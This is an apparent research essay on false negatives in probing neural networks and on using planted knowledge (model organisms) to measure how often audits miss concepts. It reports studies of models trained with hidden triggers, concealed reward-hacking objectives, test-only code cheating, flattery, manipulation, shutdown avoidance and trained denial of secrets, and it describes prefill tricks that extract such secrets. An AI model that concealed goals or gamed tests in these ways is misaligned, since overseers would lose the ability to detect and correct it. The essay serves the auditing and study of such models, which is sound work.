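| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Black moves first, so "mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. Let m be +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let s be +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. The disc is black when m × s = +1.

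| Move number | Whose disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Mine | Black |
| Odd | Yours | White |
| Even | Mine | White |
| Even | Yours | Black |

The two black cases are diagonally opposite, like the two cases in which Noor believes the statement, so a linear probe learns almost nothing about colour from a network that stores m and s separately, though it can still identify the empty squares. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 53% + 47%/2, or about 76% of the time. This is close to the linear probe's score of 75%.

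The probe with a hidden layer succeeded because it could do the multiplication itself. Its success correctly showed that the information was present, but misleadingly suggested that the format was nonlinear. Interventions confirmed that the network used the information. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, the network's predicted moves mostly became those that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when the activations were left alone.

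A researcher could have noticed the problem without guessing the right labels. A linear probe for colour trained only on odd moves would do well, because black is always "mine" on those moves. It would then get nearly every colour backwards when tested on even moves. A score far below chance is a good sign that something in the data reverses the label.

Labels for social concepts can easily have the same flaw. In stories about Anna and Ben, a researcher may label whether Anna is mistaken, while the network records whether the person in the latest sentence is mistaken. If that person is sometimes Anna and sometimes Ben, a linear probe for "Anna is mistaken" could fail even though the network tracks mistakes. An auditor should therefore try labels based on name, order of mention and role in the question before concluding that the network lacks the concept.

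Splitting the data risks giving the probe part of the answer. If an auditor trained a probe only on BigToM stories in which Noor sees the swap, her beliefs would match the truth, so a detector of true statements would look like a detector of her beliefs. A split is a good way to discover the right labels, but the final test should use all the data.

### Reading the wrong layer or token

Probes on most of Mistral's attention heads predicted the protagonist's belief no better than chance, and the informative heads were in the middle layers. If probes on 30 of the 1,024 heads were 78% accurate and the rest were at chance, the average accuracy would be 50.8%. An auditor who reported that average would hide a clear positive result. Reporting the best head's accuracy avoids this, provided the auditor chooses the head on one set of stories and tests it on another.

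The choice of token matters as much. An auditor who probed only the colour words in the stories by Steele and colleagues would miss the model's choice between belief and fact, which it makes at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues also cite 2025 work on task representations that a probe can decode throughout a prompt but that affect the output only at particular tokens. A concept may therefore be easiest to decode at tokens where it doesn't affect the output.

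Researchers often average over tokens to avoid choosing one, but this can hide a signal. Suppose only one token in a 100-token text carries the concept. At that token, positive and negative examples differ by 3 units on the probe's scale, and each token's score varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads the right token is correct 93% of the time. Averaging over all 100 tokens shrinks the difference to 0.03 but the random variation only to 0.1, so accuracy falls to 56%.

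An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It computes

score = Σ_t a_t (w·x_t) + b

where x_t is the activation at token t and the weights a_t come from applying softmax to q·x_t. The vector q is learned along with w. If the probe puts nearly all of its weight on the right token, it recovers most of the lost accuracy. It also has about twice as many numbers to learn as a linear probe, so it needs more examples.

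In the comparison with sparse autoencoders, ordinary probes improved when they used every token, but a probe doesn't always need to learn which tokens to read. In the *Telling FIBS* tests on politically motivated falsehoods, averaged linear probes did almost as well as the transformer probe.

### Information in the form of a pointer

A network may represent information it can use to look up a fact before it represents the fact itself. In the story about Carla's cup, Llama-3-70B's activation at the final token contains an ordering ID for many layers before it contains the word "coffee". If the drinks and their order vary independently across stories, a probe trained to predict the drink from that ID would do no better than guessing, even though the model is about to give the right answer. A probe trained to predict "first or second" should succeed at the same layers.

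Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model would work this way. It processes the story before it receives the question, so it stores information alongside the story's words and builds the pointers when the question arrives. An auditor who gave the network only a story and recorded the activation at the last full stop could therefore miss even the pointer. A negative result from stories alone is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent than one from stories followed by questions.

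### Inputs that never evoke the concept

A probe cannot find a concept in a network's activations if the probing data never cause the network to use it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 example in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with a hidden trigger. Such a model might behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. The researchers calculated a direction by averaging the difference in activations between paired prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. That direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. But if every test prompt had said 2023, there would have been no triggered inputs to separate, and an auditor would have found no sign of the hidden behaviour.

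The Othello network also gives a milder case. The accuracy of the board probes drops towards the end of the game, when the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts, since few squares are still empty and most of them are legal moves. They can't tell whether the network stops computing the whole board because the rest is unnecessary or because it is hard to compute. Either way, an auditor who sampled only late positions would underestimate what the network represents earlier in the game.

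A model trained only on scientific text, such as chemistry papers, may process standard false-belief stories like "Sally puts a marble in a basket" poorly. Its activations might then not show whatever concept of a mistaken person it has. A better test would be a story that resembles its training text, such as one in which a technician relabels a flask while a colleague is away. An auditor should also check that the model can answer simple factual questions about the story. If it can't, a failed probe for the colleague's belief is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

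### Too few examples, or too much regularisation

Even with the right label, layer, token and inputs, the probe still has to find one direction among thousands. A simple model shows how many examples this takes. Suppose the activations for positive and negative examples form two round clouds with the same spread in each of d dimensions. Their centres are δ apart, measured in standard deviations. If the probe's direction is the difference between the two average activations in n training examples, split equally between the classes, its accuracy on new examples is roughly

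accuracy = Φ( (δ/2) × δ / √(δ² + 4d/n) )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z. The term 4d/n is the error in the estimated direction, which grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. If δ is 2, the ideal direction gives 84%. With 4,096 dimensions, the probe does much worse until it has a lot of data.

| Training examples | Approximate accuracy |
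|---|---|
| 200 | 59% |
| 400 | 62% |
| 4,000 | 76% |
| 40,000 | 83% |

BigToM's items are variants of only 200 stories, so its effective number of examples may be far below 5,000. Reducing the activations to 100 principal components would raise the accuracy of a probe trained on 200 examples to about 79%, as long as those components preserve the concept. If they don't, the reduction itself causes a false negative.

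Real activations don't form round clouds, so these figures are only a guide, but the problem occurs in practice. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes needed around 100,000 training samples to converge, although each of the network's activations has only 512 numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) cut the training data in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* from about 40,000 sentences to as few as 400. Probes that identified parts of speech kept most of their accuracy, but probes that identified which word each word depends on grammatically got significantly worse. Detecting beliefs is probably more like the harder task, since beliefs depend on how several parts of a text relate to each other.

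*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of probes missing information that must have been present. It compares probes on BERT, a language model, with probes on word vectors that ignore context. A BERT activation almost certainly identifies its word, so it can't contain less information about the word's part of speech than the word alone does. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less of this information from BERT than from the word vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data.

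Regularisation can also make a probe miss a concept. Researchers often add a penalty, λ‖w‖², to a probe's loss to keep its weights small and prevent overfitting. But a concept that causes only small changes in the activations needs large weights. To move a probe's score by 3, a signal of size 10 needs a weight of 0.3, while a signal of size 0.1 needs a weight of 30. The penalty on the second weight is 10,000 times as large, so a strong λ can stop the probe from detecting the concept even if the signal is reliable. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread removes part of the problem. Hewitt and Liang found settings that worked for most kinds of regularisation, but the range of working settings was never broad, so a probe's failure at one value of λ is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

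### A label that cuts across the network's own category

A network can also represent something broader than the label. For example, it might have a direction that perfectly detects out-of-date records, including mistaken people, old photographs and old maps. An auditor tests a probe for false belief on data in which half the stories are about mistaken people, a quarter are about old photographs and a quarter are about people who are right. A probe that reads this direction is correct on the first and last groups, so it scores 75%, which looks like a weak representation of false belief. If the other half were all about old photographs, it would score 50%, which looks like no representation at all.

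The 50% result would correctly show that the network has nothing specific to minds. But it should not reassure anyone, because the network could use the same category to predict what a mistaken person will do. An auditor should report a probe's accuracy with and without the photograph stories.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white turned out to be the wrong way to describe the Othello board, though they seem obvious to someone watching the game. The researchers also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern, that a probe's boundary may not match the one the model uses. Instead of training a probe, they use the model's output scores to choose how to alter its activations. This keeps the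 test close to the model's computation, but it can detect only concepts that affect the next word in a way the researcher can specify.

### Concepts that are not a single direction

Some concepts may need more than one direction to represent them. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent certain concepts along a curved surface, or manifold, and describe a 2026 method that steers a model by moving its activations along such a surface.

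For example, suppose a network represents a character's emotion with two numbers. Joy is (1, 0), sadness is (−1, 0), anger is (0, 1), calm is (0, −1), and neutral is (0, 0). An auditor trains a linear probe to distinguish emotional characters from neutral ones. The neutral point is in the middle, so any line that leaves it on the "no" side can have at most two of the four emotions on the "yes" side. If half the characters are neutral and the four emotions are equally common, a linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time, and logistic regression would find no useful direction. A probe that measures the distance from the centre would be right every time. A linear probe for joy alone would also work perfectly, so an auditor who used a linear probe only for the general concept would miss that the network represents all four emotions.

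Whether a representation is linear can also depend on the researcher's choice of units. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects, a quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly.

Crowding is another obstacle, because the directions of different concepts overlap. Garg and colleagues write a linear probe's reading as

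reading of concept i = Σ_j z_j (b_i·a_j)

where z_j is the strength of concept j, a_j is the direction the network uses for it, and b_i is the probe's direction. Every other concept that is present interferes with the reading unless its direction is perpendicular to the probe's. If each one adds 0.05, five of them add 0.25, and twenty add 1, as much as the concept itself. A long story with many characters may therefore hide a belief that the same probe could find in a short one.

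### How powerful the probe should be

Researchers have argued for years about whether probes should be simple or powerful. Hewitt and Liang argue for simple ones by comparing accuracy on part-of-speech labels with accuracy on the random labels of their control task. A linear probe on ELMo, an older language model, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added almost nothing on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, so its accuracy on the real labels was weaker evidence about the network.

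Pimentel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by treating probing as a measurement of information. Any probe gives a lower bound:

information about the label ≥ uncertainty about the label − the probe's average loss

A label that is "yes" half the time has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A probe that predicts it with an average loss of 0.8 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.2 bits of information about it, and one with a loss of 0.3 bits shows at least 0.7. The probe with the lower loss always gives the tighter lower bound, regardless of the probe's size. A probe that only guesses has a loss of 1 bit and shows only that the activations contain at least zero bits. This is true of any network, so a negative result is weak evidence that the information is absent.

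Pimentel and colleagues also prove, awkwardly for their own approach, that a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, as long as no two sentences produce identical activations. The same argument applies to beliefs. A perfect probe for Sally's belief would therefore normally succeed even on an untrained model, so an auditor can't expect to show that the information is absent. It is more useful to ask whether the network has made the information easier to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues suggest that research focus on this "ease of extraction".

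Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure it directly. They imagine one person who has the activations and the labels, and must send the labels to somebody who has only the activations. The description length is the total number of bits this takes. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both people train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, then use it to compress the next block.

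For example, sending 1,000 balanced yes/no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the first 100 labels take one bit each. A probe trained on them might reduce the next 100 to 0.8 bits each. Training on 200 labels might reduce the next 200 to 0.5 bits each, and training on 400 might reduce the last 600 to 0.3 bits each. The total is 100 + 80 + 100 + 180 = 460 bits. The more examples a probe needs to learn a concept, the longer the concept's description.

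Description length distinguished real parts of speech from the control task more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, but the description lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits. Description length also varied less than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the probe's settings.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that the selection criteria of Hewitt and Liang and of Pimentel and colleagues have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and that they mostly agree in practice. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends considering a probe's accuracy and complexity together.

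The strongest probe that the data can support is the right choice for an auditor checking that a concept is absent. Barez and colleagues recommend minimally expressive probes unless there is a good reason for something more complex. This is sensible advice for someone claiming to have found a concept, because the main danger is crediting the network with something the probe computed itself. Someone claiming that a concept is missing risks overlooking something the network does represent, and a powerful probe's failure is stronger evidence of absence than a simple probe's. An audit that used only linear probes for black and white would have missed the Othello network's representation of the board.

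A powerful probe might also succeed on an untrained network. The auditor should therefore train the same probe on an untrained copy and on the input words, and compare the description lengths with the trained model's. A shorter length for the trained model would mean that it makes the concept easier to extract than those baselines do. The auditor should also run simple probes, because a larger probe can do worse when data are limited.

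*Refit the Probe* (2026) is a good example of a well-supported negative result. It compared small networks trained on labels about content with others trained on labels about size. In the first group, a linear probe at one layer of a transformer scored 0.961 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969. In the second, the scores were 0.560 and 0.525, so adding a hidden layer did not help. The paper also trained control probes on shuffled labels, with ten shuffles across three trained copies of each model, and these stayed at the baseline. The failure could still have other causes, but a reader can rule out the most obvious one, that the linear probe was too simple.

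### What a negative report must state

A report that "probes found no representation of belief" is hard to interpret without the following details.

1. **Labels.** The exact definition of the concept and every alternative tried, such as labelling by character's name, by order of mention or by role in the question.
2. **Locations.** The layers, tokens and components tested, with the result for each and not only an average. If the report gives the best one, it should also give the number tried and confirm that the score comes from separate data.
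3. **Inputs.** The source of the texts, whether a question followed each story, and how well the model answered factual questions about them.
4. **Amount of data.** The number of independent templates as well as the number of examples, the size of the activations, and whether accuracy was still rising when the data ran out.
5. **Probes.** Every type, from linear to the most powerful, with the range of regularisation and whether the researcher rescaled the activations.
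6. **Baselines.** The scores of the same probes on shuffled labels, on the input words and on an untrained copy of the network.
7. **Uncertainty.** The variation across random seeds and data splits, and the highest accuracy that the results can't exclude. With 200 independent test stories, for instance, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a true accuracy of 56% remains possible.
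8. **Sensitivity.** How often the same procedure, with the same amount of data, finds a concept that the researcher knows to be there.

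## Measuring a probe's sensitivity with planted knowledge

An auditor can't measure a probe's sensitivity on the model under audit, because they don't yet know whether that model has the concept. They need to measure it on other models in which somebody has deliberately planted the concept. Medical laboratories similarly run a test on a sample known to contain the virus, called a positive control. If that sample tests negative, they don't trust patients' negative results either.

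For a science-only model, it could work like this.

1. A team separate from the auditor makes 40 copies of the model. It trains 20 of them on text about people and their mistaken beliefs, with different text for each copy, and the other 20 on the same amount of extra chemistry.
2. The team checks that the planted knowledge took hold, for example by asking each copy where a mistaken character will look for something.
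3. The auditor receives the 40 copies in random order, without knowing how many contain a plant, and runs the same tests on each one as on the original model.
4. The team counts how many of the planted copies the auditor flagged, which estimates the sensitivity, and how many of the others, which estimates the false-alarm rate.

The auditor must not know which copies of the model contain planted knowledge. An auditor who knows there is something to find will probably keep trying new layers and labels until one works, but give up sooner on the original model.

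### Knowledge that a model hides

Researchers call models altered in this way model organisms. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models, made by altering eight language models with each of twelve sets of questions. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, Bob's mistake is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

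The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, to see whether they would still report the truth when the model's own answer was wrong. They scored each probe by

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% in a harder test, where the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

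These averages hide large differences between methods. In Mistral-7B, the best method's score on the harder test fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 when the questions used a mixture of wordings instead of one. The score of a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels fell from 0.67 to −0.01. An auditor who had tested this second method with a single wording would have badly overestimated its sensitivity to questions worded in different ways.

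*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) planted knowledge of the user's gender in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 questions whose helpful answer depends on the user's gender, with all the answers suited to one gender. They then trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. They trained other models to keep a word secret, or to follow a coded instruction without revealing it.

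A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, with or without help from interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoder features improved its guesses in most settings, as did the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into scores for the next word, as if the network ended there. The researchers also applied the tools to the original models, which had no secret, and found no benefit except for the coded instruction, which the original could already partly decode. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell whether the smaller model succeeded because of the planted secret or because of the question.

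The tools worked less well when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. The auditor did better by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue, and could then identify the gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. If a science-only model had learned to hide something, an auditor might therefore find it sooner by manipulating the conversation than by training a probe.

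### Hidden objectives and audit benchmarks

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the reward model's errors and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them could inspect its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoder features, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it. Anthropic later tested natural language autoencoders on the same model.

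The result is encouraging, but four teams and one plant are too few to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make the user emotionally attached. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

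The researchers planted the behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning some on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour, and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every copy not to confess by showing it evasive answers, and for some copies they also penalised answers that gave the secret away. The table shows how the agent's success changed when it had tools that read or modify activations, compared with ordinary conversation alone.

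| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change with activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers only | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Evasive answers only | Almost none |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing as well | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | Down 3.8 points |

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and only 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool, which didn't use activations, had a second language model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. It raised overall success from 35.5% to 58.0%.

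Some audits failed even though a tool had found the evidence. One group of models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole audit, including whoever interprets the output, and testing the probe alone will overestimate it.

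Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would flag a model without one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each planted model with an unplanted control, then trains a small fraction of the parameters in both on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. For all five behaviours tested, including sycophancy and avoiding shutdown, the planted model learned the behaviour faster than its control. Measuring a false-alarm rate requires this kind of pairing, but an auditor with only one suspicious model has no control to compare it with.

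### Networks with a known algorithm

When researchers plant knowledge by fine-tuning, they know what the model has learned, but not where or in what format it is stored. *Tracr* (2023) solves this problem with a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which component holds each variable. These weights look very unlike those of a trained network, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers. It trains them so that swapping activations between inputs has the effects the program implies, and penalises any contribution from components that should play no part.

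*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these networks, with 163 labelled components, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. A researcher could build another such network to solve the Sally-Anne task. Its program would record where Sally believes the marble is and stop updating that record when she leaves. If a probe missed the record, the fault would lie with the probe, since the researcher would know the record's layer, token and format. But these networks are tiny, and a probe that works on one may still fail on a large model, where thousands of other concepts interfere.

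### The missing control for minds

None of the experiments covered here plants the ability to attribute beliefs to people and then measures how often a probe finds it. The gender-keeping model comes fairly close, but it learned one fact about one user, and Gemma had already learned the concept of gender. The behaviours in *AuditBench* include flattery and emotional manipulation, but Llama had already learned about both from ordinary text. Fine-tuning changed how these models used what they had already learned about people, whereas a science-only model would have to learn it from scratch, possibly in a different format.

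The quirky models are another near miss. Some of the prompts ask what a character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a particular city is in the Northern hemisphere. Bob's rule is that a city is in the north if it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Paris and wrong about New York. The model has learned something about a named person's false beliefs, which most planted knowledge doesn't include. But it would learn the same rule if "Bob" were the name of a faulty navigation device, so learning the rule doesn't require a concept of a person.

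For a proper control, researchers would start with copies of a model trained on scientific text. They would train one set of copies further on stories in which people are mistaken for many different reasons, and a matching set on stories about thermostats and cameras with out-of-date information. They would then count how often the auditor's probes flagged each set. If the probes flagged both equally often, they would be detecting stale records. If they flagged neither, their failure to flag the original model would be uninformative.

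### Plants that are too easy to find

The main objection to planted knowledge is that it may be much easier to find than knowledge a model picked up in passing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including 20 they had trained on documents presenting false facts as true. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these differences into words, many of the words were about the subject of the fine-tuning. The differences for a model that had learned false facts about baking, for example, produced words about cooking. Adding the differences to a model's activations while it wrote also made its text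 resemble its fine-tuning data.

An AI agent with access to these differences and five messages to the model identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 messages but no access to the differences. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second. *Diff Mining* (2026) identifies the subject from differences in the models' output scores instead, and succeeds on the same kinds of model.

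Minder and colleagues think that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards that subject on every input. Removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Training on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace, so the trace seems to be readable because the fine-tuning data is narrow.

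This trace matters less for a labelled probe than for methods that compare two models. A shift that is the same on every input moves the activations for true-belief and false-belief stories equally, so it can't help a linear probe tell them apart. But narrow training could exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of story, which would make the probe's task easier. The fine-tuning technique also affected Mallen and colleagues' best method, which recovered 76% of the gap when they trained only small additions to the weights and 69% when they trained all the weights.

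Planted knowledge can also be unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with harmless quirks and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Clumsy fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models that kept less. The researchers also planted biases in 163 medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Racial bias was easier to detect in models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but gender bias was harder to detect in models that kept more of their conversational quality. So an auditor can't assume that a probe's real sensitivity is slightly lower than the measured one.

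*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the planting method itself affects how easily planted knowledge is found. The researchers planted three quirks, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of four interpretability tools still varied widely between methods. No method consistently produced the easiest quirks to find, but quirks worked into the model's normal training were often among the hardest. Quirks passed on by training a fresh model on an altered model's answers were generally much harder still.

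### Dilution and dose

The simplest remedy is to mix the planted text with unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that one unrelated text for every ten planted ones reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts, none of their agents could reliably identify the subject. Mixing also made some models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, learn the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues used no unrelated data in an early draft, and their activation-based tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten unrelated conversations for every planted one.

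Wang and colleagues recommend against adding conversations by default, because doing so changed the style of the models' reasoning in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to average the altered weights with the original ones. In one model with an age bias, reducing the alteration to 80% strength restored some of the lost abilities and left the bias intact, but at 60% the bias fell below their threshold. An auditor could use the same averaging to weaken one model's plant in steps and find the point at which a probe stops detecting it.

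Unlike weakening a plant after training, planting during pretraining imitates the way a few stray pages get through a filter. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with one or eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Some of the models were also trained on inserted passages, including invented biographies and conversations between people with assigned personalities. Each passage was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

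This is a dose series, with the zero-dose passages as controls. At the same number of copies, the models generally memorised less from the larger training set, so the dose depends on how frequent the text is in the training set as well as on the number of copies. Models that saw the insertions only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while those that saw them in the last quarter remembered more than models that saw them throughout. Fine-tuning takes place after all of pretraining, so it is an extreme case of late exposure, which may be another reason why knowledge planted this way is easy to find.

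Wei and colleagues tested the models' outputs and didn't train probes, but one of their results is a warning about sensitivity. When given a username and asked to pick that person's personality from ten options, the models did little better than guessing. When given the personality and asked to pick the username from ten, the best model was right 34% of the time for conversations it had seen 64 times. An auditor who ran only the first test would have missed knowledge that the model had.

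The form of the planted text also affects what a model learns. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models from scratch on invented biographies. The models needed variation in wording and fact order to learn the facts flexibly instead of memorising the text. In *Hubble*, paraphrased biographies also gave the larger model better recall from a name alone than exact copies did, at least at high doses. Knowledge leaking into a science-only model would probably come in many wordings, so the planted text should too.

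The drawback is that each new plant may require pretraining a new model, which is expensive. Developers can avoid much of this cost by adding plants to a model they are already training. *Apertus* (2025) did this on a large scale, repeating synthetic personal information 10, 100 or 1,000 times and holding out a further set.

Another way to avoid the objection is to use knowledge that nobody planted. The Chinese models that often give false answers to politically sensitive questions occasionally answer them correctly, which shows that they know the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such subjects. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model could, and linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about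 as well. This method can't be used for knowledge that a model never reveals, which is the kind that most worries an auditor.

### From sensitivity to the probability of absence

Suppose an auditor finds the plant in all 20 planted copies. This doesn't mean that the probe never misses. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of finding all 20 is (1 − m)^20. Setting this to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

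Finding all 20 plants is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Finding 19 raises the limit to about 22%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 plants without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. The calculation assumes that the plants are independent. Twenty copies made from one story template are not, and the evidence they provide is closer to that from one plant than from twenty.

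The auditor can then use Bayes' rule to work out how much a negative result should change their mind:

P(present | negative) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability that the concept is present before the test, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. With p = 0.5, f = 0.1 and s = 0.6, this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45), or 0.31. If the sensitivity is 0.95, it is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.45), or 0.05. The table gives the result for other starting points, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 throughout. The middle column uses the lowest sensitivity consistent with finding 20 out of 20.

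| Probability before the test | After a negative, sensitivity 0.6 | After a negative, sensitivity 0.86 | After a negative, sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The starting probability must come from another source, such as an inspection of the training data. An auditor who strongly doubts the filter should remain worried after a negative result, even from a good probe.

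The false-alarm rate has little effect on what can be concluded from a negative result. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the probability that the concept is present from 0.31 to only 0.36. It matters much more for a positive result. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a starting probability of 0.5, the same increase lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.76.

The legibility objection fits into the same formula. If an auditor measures a sensitivity of 0.95 on narrowly planted knowledge, but the sensitivity for knowledge learned in passing is 0.6, the auditor will report a probability of 0.05 when it should be 0.31.

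Testing copies at several doses shows how the probes' error depends on exposure. Suppose the probes flag 19 of 20 copies that saw 256 stories about mistaken people, 12 of 20 that saw 64, and 3 of 20 that saw 16. If a model is equally likely to have seen a given dose or none, a negative result leaves a probability of 0.05, 0.31 or 0.49, respectively, that it saw that dose. A negative result therefore nearly rules out heavy exposure but is almost no evidence against light exposure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much exposure a model needs before it can use the knowledge, which the team can measure by testing the behaviour of the same copies.

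### Several probes with the same flaw

An auditor might hope to make up for a weak probe by running several. If three probes each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a concept that is present is 0.4³, or 0.064. If their false alarms are also independent, at a rate of 0.1 each, three negative results would reduce the probability that the concept is present from 0.5 to 0.08.

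Different probes' misses are rarely independent, though. Three linear probes might use different layers but the same stories and labels. If those labels don't match the network's own categories, as the labels "black" and "white" didn't in the Othello network, all three could miss the concept.

Suppose a shared flaw like this hides the concept from every probe in 30% of the models that have it, and each probe independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each probe still misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 40% overall, as before. But the probability that all three miss is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or about 0.30. Three negative results therefore leave a probability of 0.29 that the model has the concept, barely lower than the 0.31 after a single negative result. Adding a hundred more probes with the same flaw wouldn't bring the joint miss rate below 30%.

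An auditor can use planted models to detect the problem by running every probe on the same copies and counting the plants that all the probes miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. This works only if the plants don't share the flaw. If the same person writes the planted stories and the probes' training stories, the wording and labels will probably match, and the probes will find plants they would have missed in someone else's text. The team that makes the plants should therefore write its own stories without seeing the auditor's.
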